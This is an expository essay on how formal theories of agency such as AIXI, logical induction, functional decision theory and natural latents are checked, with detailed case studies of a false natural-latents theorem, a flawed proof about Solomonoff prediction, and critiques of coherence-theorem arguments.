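# How formal theories of agency are validated and how their errors are found

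## Formal theories of agency and four ways they can be wrong

A formal theory of agency is a set of definitions and theorems about how an agent forms beliefs, makes choices or changes itself. The oldest come from economics and philosophy and deal with rational choice under uncertainty. Since about 2000, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have added theories of agents that must learn about an unknown world from nothing, judge mathematical statements they cannot yet prove, or cope with accurate predictions of their behaviour. Much of this newer work is called agent foundations.

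Checking a formal theory of agency takes more than checking a piece of pure mathematics, because the theory must describe agents correctly as well as have valid proofs. A flawless proof about the wrong object is little use to someone who wants to understand a trader, a voter or a machine.

### Basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed. The environment receives those actions and returns observations and, in many theories, rewards, which are numbers that measure how well things are going. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent picks an action at each step and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. A thermostat's policy is very simple because it depends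 only on the latest temperature reading.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. An outcome here means a description of the world full enough to cover everything the agent cares about, which is how Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines it. When an agent is unsure which outcome an option will bring, it can multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. That sum is the option's expected utility:

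$$EU(X)=\sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

Suppose an agent can choose between $50 for certain and a 60% chance of $100. If its utility equals dollars, the certain $50 is worth 50 and the gamble is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so it gambles. Another agent badly needs the first $50 and assigns utilities of 0, 70 and 100 to receiving nothing, $50 and $100. For that agent, the certain $50 is worth 70 and the gamble is still worth 60, so it takes the $50. Neither agent has made a mistake, because expected utility theory limits how an agent's choices fit together but doesn't restrict what it wants.

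### Five theories

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a formal account of the best possible learner in an environment that is initially unknown to it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the policy that does best in a weighted mixture of a class of environments. In the standard version, the class contains every computable environment, and an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for it. No agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, though *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cautions that other agents may beat AIXI in a particular environment and that no computer can calculate what AIXI would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how a stronger conjecture, that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, failed for some choices of the starting weights. With one such choice,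 the agent expects any departure from a certain policy to bring it zero reward forever, so it never tests that expectation.

Logical induction concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every provable truth of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Their criterion, very roughly, is that no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time should earn unlimited profit at those prices while risking only a finite sum. They give an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that many desirable properties follow from it. For instance,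 if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. They acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and that the guarantees hold only in the long run.

Functional decision theory is a proposal about what an agent should treat as depending on its choice. In causal decision theory, the agent asks which physical act would cause the best outcome, and in evidential decision theory, it asks which act would be the best news. In functional decision theory, it asks which output of its own decision procedure would yield the best outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with a game against a psychological twin in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal agents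 defect because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so each gets $1,000. A functional agent reasons that its twin is running the same procedure and will reach the same answer, so it cooperates and each gets $1,000,000. Evidential agents also cooperate here, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they choose badly in other dilemmas. The case for the theory rests mostly on dilemmas like this one and much less on theorems.

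Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It is meant for an agent whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe in full, as is normally the case when an agent is smaller than its world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, instead of the single distribution a conventional theory would use, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over the set. The typical result is a bound on how much the agent loses because it had to learn.

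The theory of natural latents concerns translation between agents' models. A latent is a quantity that an agent's model uses to explain its observations but that the agent does not observe directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make identical predictions with different latents, and ask when the first can be certain that its latent is a function of the second's. They prove that, if the observations are independent of one another once either agent's latent is known, the first agent can be certain of this exactly when each observation is enough on its own to work out the first agent's latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is their standard example of a latent that meets both conditions: any chunk of the gas reveals it, and once it is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of another. They also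 give a version of the result for conditions that hold only approximately.

### The parts of a theory and the errors in them

These theories differ, but they have much the same parts. In logical induction, the market criterion is a definition. The restriction to traders that a computer can generate in polynomial time is an assumption, so the guarantees don't cover opponents that need more computation. The theorem is that the algorithm meets the criterion. The last part is a claim in ordinary language. Garrabrant and colleagues believe that the criterion captures a portion of what good reasoning about logical facts is. No proof in their paper could establish that, and they don't claim that one does.

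Each part can have its own kind of error. A proof error is a step in a proof that does not follow, whether or not the theorem is true. A definition error is a formal definition that does not capture the concept its author intended. An assumption error is a premise that is false in a case where someone applies the theorem. An interpretation error is a claim in ordinary language that is stronger than the theorem cited to support it.

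A small result about trading illustrates all four errors. Gustafsson opens his book with a job candidate in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the gap in pay is so large. He therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

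The result is that an agent with a fixed utility function never pays to be led round such a cycle. To see why, let the utility function cover everything the agent holds, cash included, and suppose that the agent accepts a trade only when the trade raises its utility. If it accepted all three of the dean's offers, then

$$u(A) < u(C-\$20) < u(B-\$40) < u(A-\$60).$$

But the agent likes money, so $u(A-\$60) < u(A)$. Together, these inequalities would make $u(A)$ less than itself, which is impossible, so the agent must have refused at least one of the trades. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

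A proof error can occur even when the conclusion is true. For example, someone might shorten the proof by arguing that an agent with a utility function would never pay $60 for a contract it already holds, and therefore would never accept a series of trades with the same net result. This doesn't follow, because refusing the single trade doesn't imply refusing the series. The candidate would also refuse to pay $60 outright for a contract he already holds, yet he pays it in three instalments. The shorter proof leaves out the chain of inequalities that rules out the series.

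The definition of an outcome causes the most trouble here. Suppose the candidate says that he has not come back to where he started, because he began with a full professorship and now has one that he fought for, which he values more. If outcomes may include that much history, a utility function can rank the second above the first, and a man who keeps paying the dean $20 counts as maximising his utility. The theorem is still true, but it no longer excludes anything, because nobody ever returns to exactly the same outcome. Gustafsson recognised that with no limit on how finely one may divide outcomes, any sequence of choices is compatible with being rational. He therefore counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The theorem then excludes some choices again, but the definition now contains a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about,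 and a reader who rejects that judgement will not be persuaded by the proof.

Assumption errors come from the conditions the proof relied on, one of which was that the trades come to an end. Gustafsson discusses an endless series of offers in which every trade leaves the agent a little richer, but an agent who accepts all of them must give everything back and pay a penalty. An agent that considers only the current offer accepts each one, because each trade raises its utility, and it ends up worse off than it started even though nothing is wrong with its utility function. The proof fails here because its chain of inequalities has no last term. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight could not be rationally required to accept every offer, since it would see at the first one where the series leads. That reply is fair, but it adds foresight to the premises.

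Money-pump reasoning also assumes that preferences are fixed. A contributor to the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* lists, among the premises of this reasoning, that past trades do not influence what the agent now wants. Ordinary behaviour often violates that premise. For example, someone who swaps a week by the sea for a week in the mountains, and afterwards pays to swap back, may simply have grown tired of the mountains.

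One way to find an interpretation error is to check whether a result has been confused with its converse. "An agent with a utility function avoids these losses" does not imply "an agent that avoids these losses has a utility function". *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes an agent that avoids the losses without having a utility function. The agent prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album to the other. It isn't indifferent between them either, because adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make it prefer the egg. No utility function fits these attitudes. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the agent would prefer the egg with the extra dollar, and if they had unequal utility, it would already prefer one of them.

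Such an agent might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up worse off than it started. It can avoid this by never taking an option that it ranks below something it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at gaps of this kind. He also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive (preferring X to Y and Y to Z means preferring X to Z), it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. More broadly, he was criticizing the habit among AI safety writers of citing "coherence theorems" to support the reversed claim.

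Gustafsson would not accept this agent as a model of rationality. He considers the policy of sticking to a plan whenever one does not prefer to abandon it, and argues that abandoning the plan at the last step would not be irrational. He may be right, but his argument is about what rationality requires. The reversed claim was about every agent that avoids losses, so one such agent that keeps to its rule is enough to refute it.

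A method that exposes one of these errors can easily miss the others. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language, would reject the shorter proof about the $60. It would accept the theorem with history-laden outcomes, because every step of that version is valid. Watching real people trade might reveal that their tastes shift between offers, which bears on the premises, but it could not reveal a bad step in the proof of a true theorem, since the predictions would still be right. The reversed claim about utility functions may appear only in words, in which case a reader has to compare the sentence with the theorem and notice that the condition and conclusion have been swapped. Repairs need checking too. Gustafsson's definition of an outcome, for example, removes one problem by adding a philosophical commitment.

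### Mathematics, science or neither

People who work on these theories disagree about what would count as success. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, holds that the field differs from both ordinary science and ordinary mathematics. Scientists look for theories that predict what they observe, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and those theorems need not describe the world. Altair, who does this research himself, wants to understand a real phenomenon, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he is not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

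Altair runs no experiments and has trouble imagining a useful one. The powerful agents that interest him do not exist, and he thinks building one to study it would be far too dangerous. He also thinks today's AI systems do not show the phenomenon he wants to study. The facts he needs are already available, but he does not yet understand them. His precedent is the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what computers can and cannot do, before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and Altair doubts that experiments helped Turing.

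Mateusz Bagiński commented that the example made him take seriously the possibility that armchairs and whiteboards might be enough, though he added that agents could turn out to resemble complex systems, which have to be simulated and observed. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two other commenters, gjm and dsj, replied that the practical work came later and that the 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair answered that he was not very confident of his version. The correction doesn't hurt his point about method, since Turing still succeeded without a laboratory, but it makes the precedent less reassuring. Hilbert's problem was to find a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a mathematical statement is provable, and a proof that no such procedure exists would settle it. Agent foundations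 has no question that precise, so its researchers have no comparably clear way to know when they have finished.

The longest objection came from an anonymous commenter, who wanted experiments because elegant mathematics is so easy to produce. The commenter argued that for every model that captures a real system there are vast numbers of similar-looking models that don't, and that we remember the few that turned out useful. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise. Humans and current AI systems are both available for study, and the commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about either. Another commenter, aysja, replied with a list of ideas that began with thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Szilard's on Maxwell's demon, and pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. The anonymous commenter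 answered that those ideas lasted because scientists then checked them against observation.

Altair thought that part of this criticized a claim he had not made. By experiments he meant things like running code on neural networks, and he had not ruled out every contact with reality. He wrote that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems but doesn't have one yet after about three years. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, offered a modest example of a possible test. He had predicted that language models without special training would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from the kind of simplicity weighting that AIXI uses. He reported that they apparently are, though he called the connection "very loose".

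Much of this quarrel arises because the two sides have different errors in mind. The anonymous commenter is right about assumptions: somebody has to check whether a premise holds of actual agents before applying the theorem. But he goes too far when he writes that a researcher who cannot see how experiments are relevant has "precisely zero means" of discovering that a theory is inappropriate. The egg and album examples refuted a widely repeated claim without any experiment. Altair is still choosing definitions, and at that stage invented cases can expose serious flaws, though they can't show whether the definition that survives describes anything people will build.

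Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind both logical induction and functional decision theory, have defended such work on other grounds. They want conceptual clarity, so that the people who eventually build advanced systems know what good reasoning is, and do not expect to use the logical induction criterion to prove mathematically that an AI system reasons without error. The researchers compare the situation to trying to launch a rocket before anyone has invented calculus or orbital mechanics. Trial and error might eventually get something off the planet, but a launch that has to work the first time needs that theory, even if nobody ever proves that the finished rocket is safe. They also point to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C should mark the end of a piece of text, which looked minor but was still causing security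 holes decades later.

This aim is reasonable, and the familiar complaints that nobody can run AIXI and that logical induction is hopelessly slow matter less if the purpose was to understand what an ideal would be. But the aim also makes failure harder to recognise. A designer who has absorbed a bad definition of good reasoning may feel that things have become much clearer, with no obvious failure, like a collapsed bridge, to reveal the mistake.

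## False theorems and how they were found

In August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell posted proofs of two theorems about natural latents, and both proofs were wrong. One of the theorems is false, as counterexamples show. Wentworth and Lorell had used it to prove the other theorem, which is true, at least with a larger constant than they first claimed. Lorell posted a new proof of the true theorem a year later.

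### The resampling theorem

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by two conditions, mediation (the observations are independent given the latent) and redundancy (each observation alone reveals the latent). In the strict ("deterministic") version of redundancy, each observation fixes the latent's value. In the loose ("stochastic") version, each observation only has to support the same estimate of the latent as all of them together. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Either batch gives nearly as good an estimate of the bias as both do, so the bias roughly meets the loose version, but no finite number of tosses reveals it exactly. The loose version also allows a latent to include irrelevant information. For example, the bias combined with the result of an unrelated dice roll qualifies as well as the bias alone. The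 strict version excludes this combination because the tosses carry no information about the dice.

Real cases seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short. They use KL divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for a distribution P:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. It grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely, and swapping P and Q generally changes the answer. For two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a latent $\Lambda$, the redundancy error for $X_2$ compares the true distribution with one in which the latent depends on $X_2$ alone:

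$$\epsilon_2 = D\big(P[X_1,X_2,\Lambda]\;\|\;P[X_1,X_2]\,P[\Lambda\mid X_2]\big)$$

The error for $X_1$, written $\epsilon_1$, has the same form.

Resampling means discarding the latent and drawing a new one from a single observation. In the coin example, this means looking only at the afternoon's tosses, working out how plausible each bias is, and picking a bias at random with those probabilities. The new latent has no redundancy error for the afternoon batch, since it was drawn from that batch alone. The morning batch is harder to check, but it seems that it should still be nearly as informative about the new latent as both batches together. The old latent contained only information that both batches carried, so redrawing it from one of them should change very little.

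Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed to prove that if both redundancy errors are at most $\epsilon$, and the new latent comes from $X_2$, then its error for $X_1$ is at most $9\epsilon$. They also ran a computer search for the worst case. The new error reached about four times the sum of the two old ones, in cases where one old error was much larger than the other. They concluded that the best constant was probably about 4 and pointed out the step in the proof that someone might tighten to reach it.

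### A full day looking for a bug

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood wanted that tighter bound. They had worked through the proof carefully and were confident of every step. Before trying to improve the bound, they looked for numerical evidence that a smaller constant would hold, and their program returned cases that violated the bound even with the existing constant. One of the pair was "totally convinced" that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code.

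The suspicion was reasonable, because the violations came from distributions with nearly all the probability on one outcome, so the calculation depended on the logarithms of very small numbers. A computer's standard arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If a program stores a probability as 1 − 10⁻¹², only about four of those digits are left to describe the part that differs from 1. Gillen and Harwood had already seen occasional errors from this loss of precision, so they moved the calculation to SymPy, a program that works with formulas symbolically and can evaluate them to many more digits. The violation remained. The new error was more than ten times the larger of the two old errors, and the theorem allowed at most nine times.

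Gillen and Harwood posted the counterexample in October 2025. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had found similar violations themselves, also with almost all the weight on one outcome, but had attributed them to numerical error. Gillen and Harwood had also blamed the computation at first, but they needed to know the true constant, which gave them a reason to keep investigating.

Using more digits can't completely rule out a software fault, and Gillen and Harwood later reported that SymPy sometimes loses precision without warning. But Wentworth and Lorell also took a limit algebraically, so rounding can't explain their result. They let the small probabilities in the counterexample go to zero and got a formula for the ratio of new error to old, which grows without bound as another parameter increases. Gillen and Harwood then found their own case in which the ratio goes to infinity, so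 replacing 9 with a bigger number would not make the theorem true.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose two detectors both go off with some tiny probability $p$, only the second goes off with the same probability $p$, and otherwise neither does. Let the latent be whether the first detector went off. This latent mediates perfectly, and the first detector determines it exactly, so both of those errors are zero. The second detector leaves doubt only when it goes off, which happens with probability $2p$, and the chance that the first did too is then one half. The error for the second detector is therefore $2p\ln 2$, or about $1.39p$.

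Now resample the latent from the second detector. If that detector is silent, the new latent is "no". If it went off, a fair coin decides between "yes" and "no". Consider an occasion when only the second detector goes off. Someone watching both detectors gives "yes" a probability of one half. Someone watching only the first sees it silent, as it nearly always is, and gives "yes" a probability of about $p/2$. These estimates differ by a factor of $1/p$, and KL divergence charges for the logarithm of that factor. The new error for the first detector comes to roughly

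$$p\left(\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1p+0.15\right)$$

Dividing this by the old error of $1.39p$ gives about 2.6 when $p$ is one in a thousand and 5.1 when it is one in a million. At one in a trillion the ratio is 10.1, which breaks the theorem, and at $10^{-24}$ it is 20. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values has some positive probability. Giving the impossible combinations here a far smaller probability than $p$ satisfies that assumption and hardly changes the figures.)

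Before resampling, the latent is never "yes" when only the second detector goes off, so this combination adds nothing to the original errors, which are averages over what originally happened. After resampling, the latent is "yes" half the time that only the second detector goes off, and the new error counts those cases heavily. The example also helps explain why a numerical search could suggest a constant of about 4. In this family the bound of 9 holds until $p$ is down to about $2\times10^{-11}$, and a search among more ordinary distributions would find only modest ratios.

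### The step that failed

Gillen and Harwood found the bad step in the three-step proof only after they had the counterexample. Having one makes a bad step easier to find, because at least one step of the proof must be false when applied to the counterexample.

Wentworth and Lorell first diluted the latent, replacing it with a copy that equals the original with some small probability and is otherwise a constant. Dilution multiplies all the errors by the same small number, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the theorem had a counterexample with large errors, it would also have one with arbitrarily small errors, so it was enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.

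They then replaced KL divergence with an approximation that is easier to handle:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\approx 2\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

If the square roots of the probabilities are used as coordinates, the sum on the right is a squared straight-line distance, so the proof can finish with the triangle inequality. Three steps lead from the prediction based on $X_2$ to the new prediction based on $X_1$, and each is at most $\sqrt\epsilon$ long in suitable units. The distance between the two predictions is therefore at most $3\sqrt\epsilon$, and its square is at most $9\epsilon$.

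Dilution works as claimed, and the geometry is sound. The approximation is also standard, but it requires Q(x)/P(x) to be near 1 for every outcome x. Dilution makes the probabilities of the interesting outcomes small without bringing their ratios any closer to 1.

Gillen and Harwood made this point with distributions over just two outcomes. Suppose that P gives outcome 0 a probability of $z$ while Q gives it $4z$, with the remainder on outcome 1 in both cases. As $z$ shrinks, P and Q both put nearly everything on outcome 1, and in that sense they come together. For small $z$,

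$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\approx z\ln\tfrac14+3z\approx1.61z,$$

while the approximation gives

$$2\left(\sqrt z-\sqrt{4z}\right)^2=2z.$$

The approximation never improves as the errors get smaller. The true value is about 0.81 times the approximate one whether $z$ is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

A discrepancy of 19% would only have changed the constant, but the proof allows P and Q to differ by more than a factor of 4 on outcome 0. If Q gives that outcome a millionth of the probability that P does, the KL divergence is about $12.8z$ and the approximation is still about $2z$. As Q's probability shrinks further, the divergence grows without limit, while the approximation never rises above roughly $2z$. The geometric argument therefore bounded only the approximation, and the KL divergence can be arbitrarily many times larger.

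To justify the approximation, Wentworth and Lorell had argued that a small KL divergence forces P and Q to be close in straight-line distance, and that KL divergence is a smooth function as long as all the probabilities are positive. Both statements are true, and they would justify the approximation if P stayed fixed while Q approached it, but under dilution P changes too. When they first looked at the objection, they noted that the terms left out of the approximation still shrink to zero, so the flaw was not obviously fatal. However, the divergence shrinks at the same rate as those terms. After studying the code and the algebra, they agreed that the step was invalid.

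One reader had come close to finding the problem, commenting on the post that dilution "feels like magic" and that they were "kinda suspicious" of it, but that everything else made sense. There was nothing wrong with dilution itself, and the approximation would have been fine in many other proofs. The error was using them together, which is easy to miss when checking one step at a time.

### What had depended on the false theorem

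During the discussion, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance above 80% that they were facing "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The main result they lost was a theorem they had wanted for months. In April 2025 they had offered a $500 bounty for settling whether a latent that approximately meets the loose conditions guarantees that some latent meets the strict conditions about as well. In August they announced a proof and closed the bounty with a post titled *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

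The first step in that proof was resampling, which gave a latent with zero error on one redundancy condition and only slightly larger errors on the other conditions. The next step was to consider latents that couldn't be improved on one condition without getting worse on another. If such a latent also has zero error on the chosen redundancy condition, some of its values are interchangeable, and merging them produces a latent that is a function of the observations. The argument needs resampling to get that zero error. One of the authors had told a reader that unimprovable latents don't always have it, and that the resampling step was "load bearing".

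The detector example is not a counterexample to this larger theorem, because its latent is already a function of the first detector. The error in the false theorem therefore invalidated the proof but gave no reason to think the conclusion was wrong. Gillen spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the conclusion and found none. Harwood then reported, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, that he and Gillen had compared the best strict latent with the best loose one across a family of distributions, ranging from perfect correlation between two observations to complete independence. Harwood judged by eye from the graph that the strict latent's total error was never more than twice the loose one's.

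He also showed that two very simple latents go a long way. A latent that copies one observation has no mediation error, and it does well on redundancy when the observations are closely correlated. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and it does well on mediation when the observations are nearly independent. Taking the better of the two gives a strict latent whose error is at most

$$\min\{\,I(X;Y),\;H(X\mid Y),\;H(Y\mid X)\,\}$$

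Here $I(X;Y)$ is the information the two observations share, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left about X once you know Y. If the total error of a loose latent were always at least some fixed fraction of this quantity, the larger theorem would follow. Harwood and Gillen had not proved that, and he warned that the graphs covered only one family, though other families they had tried gave similar results.

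In August 2026 Lorell posted a new proof, checked by a proof assistant, that supported what the numerical pattern had suggested. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some strict latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any loose latent. Contributors have since reported lowering the constant to 96, and one reported that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. The larger theorem's conclusion was therefore true even though its original proof was invalid, but it is not yet known whether the constant can be as small as Wentworth and Lorell originally thought.

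The resampling theorem needed a different kind of repair, since it was false as stated. At the end of October 2025, about two weeks after the counterexample, Lorell proved a version that measures errors by Jensen-Shannon divergence. This compares each of two distributions with their average:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D\!\left(P\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)+\tfrac12 D\!\left(Q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)$$

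The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2. In the detector example, the troublesome occasions now cost at most $p\ln2$ instead of an amount that grows with $\ln(1/p)$. The square root of this divergence also behaves as a true distance, so the route between two points is never shorter for taking a detour. Lorell could therefore use the old geometry directly and leave out the approximation. With errors measured in the new way and the latent redrawn from $X_2$, the new error for $X_1$ is at most

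$$\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\right)^2$$

If both old errors equal $\epsilon$, this is $9\epsilon$, the same constant as before. He proved a similar bound for mediation. More simply, every error of the new latent is at most $5(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\epsilon_{med})$, where $\epsilon_{med}$ is the old mediation error.

The reason to believe the new version is its proof. A reader also had a language model write a program to search for counterexamples, and it found none, but this is weak evidence because the program's main search treated every probability below $10^{-10}$ as $10^{-10}$. In the detector example, the ratio for the original, false theorem is only about 8.4 at $p = 10^{-10}$, so a search with the same setting would have missed that whole family of counterexamples.

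Lorell's version is a true theorem about a different measure of error, and he wasn't sure that he and Wentworth should adopt that measure elsewhere. KL divergence has a clear meaning as the loss from relying on one distribution when another is correct, and much of their other work uses it. The repair also couldn't simply go into the proof of the larger theorem, because that proof's later steps minimise KL errors.

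They did rescue something for KL divergence, with help from a language model. Let P be the original distribution. Let S be the version in which the latent depends only on $X_2$, and Q the version in which it depends only on $X_1$. Let R be the result of imposing the $X_1$ condition and then the $X_2$ condition. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,R)\le D(P\,\|\,Q)+D(P\,\|\,S)$$

The proof is short. S gives $X_2$ and the latent the same joint probabilities as P does, so $D(P\|R)$ equals $D(P\|S)+D(S\|R)$. And $D(S\|R)$ is at most $D(P\|Q)$, because averaging over $X_1$ cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The result measures error from the original distribution, so combinations that first appear after resampling don't count. This avoids the earlier problem, but it also means the result does not bound the error that the false theorem was about. Wentworth and Lorell had first conjectured a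 much broader result, for any pattern of dependence among the variables, but they narrowed it after Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples.

Wentworth and Lorell's main results on translation between agents are more secure. Their September 2025 paper uses the strict version of redundancy throughout. Its central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observations determines any latent that is redundant across them, and the translation result follows in a few lines without resampling. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a second proof of the central theorem. For a year, however, the September paper lacked part of its motivation, because Wentworth and Lorell had decided to largely abandon loose latents when they believed they had proved that a strict one would always be available nearby.

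### An older claim about Solomonoff's predictor

Computers were useful in the natural latents case because anyone can calculate both sides of the inequality for a particular distribution. Nobody could use such a calculation to check an earlier false claim about the prediction method underlying AIXI.

Ray Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture weighted towards simplicity, like AIXI's. In 1978 he proved that if a sequence comes from some computable probability distribution, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. The predictions can still fail to converge on sequences that together have probability zero. If a fair coin landed heads forever, for example, the predictor's probability for heads would approach 1 instead of one half.

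An endless run of heads doesn't look random, so it is natural to hope that all the exceptions are like that. Martin-Löf randomness makes the hope precise. A sequence is random in this sense if it passes every statistical test that a computer could carry out. An equivalent definition uses Solomonoff's mixture itself, written M. A sequence is random for the true distribution $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$,

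$$M(x_1\ldots x_n)\le c\,\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)$$

In other words, M never assigns the start of the sequence vastly more probability than the true distribution does, as it would if the sequence had a detectable pattern. Since M defines randomness, it would be desirable for M to predict correctly on every random sequence too. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi published a proof of this in their 1997 textbook on Kolmogorov complexity and again in a 2000 article.

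Hutter and Muchnik pointed out in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004) that the proof was wrong. They also showed that the claim itself is false for some choices of M. Different programming languages give slightly different mixtures, and the theory treats any mixture that meets a certain condition as "universal". They constructed a random sequence and a universal mixture that fails to converge on it.

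They take the true distribution to be a fair coin, so each string of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$. They build the sequence one bit at a time. The $n$th bit is 0 if M assigns the string ending in that 0 a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. If the bit is 1, M assigned at most $2^{-(n-1)}$ to the preceding string and more than $2^{-n}$ to that string followed by 0, which leaves less than $2^{-n}$ for the string followed by 1. M therefore never assigns an initial segment of the sequence more probability than the fair coin does, so the sequence is random.

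This random sequence is unusual, though. It is the first in dictionary order among the sequences to which M never gives more probability than a fair coin would, and a program can approach it step by step from below without ever being sure of having reached it. Hutter and Muchnik use this to design a predictor that gives the beginnings of the sequence plenty of probability but whose forecasts for the next bit don't settle at one half. They then mix this predictor with M, giving the new predictor the larger share. The mixture still contains every predictor that M contains, so it counts as universal, but it also forecasts this sequence badly.

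The result left open whether every universal mixture has such a sequence. By giving up universality, Hutter and Muchnik also built a narrower mixture that does converge on all random sequences. Solomonoff's theorem still holds, because the exceptional sequences have a combined probability of zero. No simulation would have exposed the false claim, because sequences generated by tossing a coin would have no chance of including an exception, and no computer can calculate M exactly.

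Finding the mistake in Li and Vitányi's argument reopened the question but did not refute their claim. Hutter listed the question as an open problem in 2003. The longer journal version, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007), gives two proofs of the negative result.

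## Correct theorems that do not support the claims made from them

A theorem can be correctly proved and still not support what people infer from it. This has happened with theorems about how a rational agent must choose, what a good controller must contain, and whether most goals give an agent a reason to seek power.

### Coherence theorems

The standard theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is an option that gives each outcome a known probability. An agent's preferences match the expected utilities of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

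- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

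This theorem does not involve losses, but the claim that AI safety writers have drawn from it and related theorems depends on them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent has exploitable vulnerabilities unless it maximises expected utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote of a large family of "coherence theorems" supporting the same conclusion. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) sets out the usual argument built on this, which is that advanced AI systems will not choose things that are worse by their own standards, so they will end up maximising expected utility and will therefore pursue goals in a consistent and possibly dangerous way.

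In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley checks what the cited theorems prove. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, but it too starts from axioms and does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. But these arguments constrain only the agent's beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs follow those rules can still have preferences that no utility function fits.

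The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. According to the theorem, an agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

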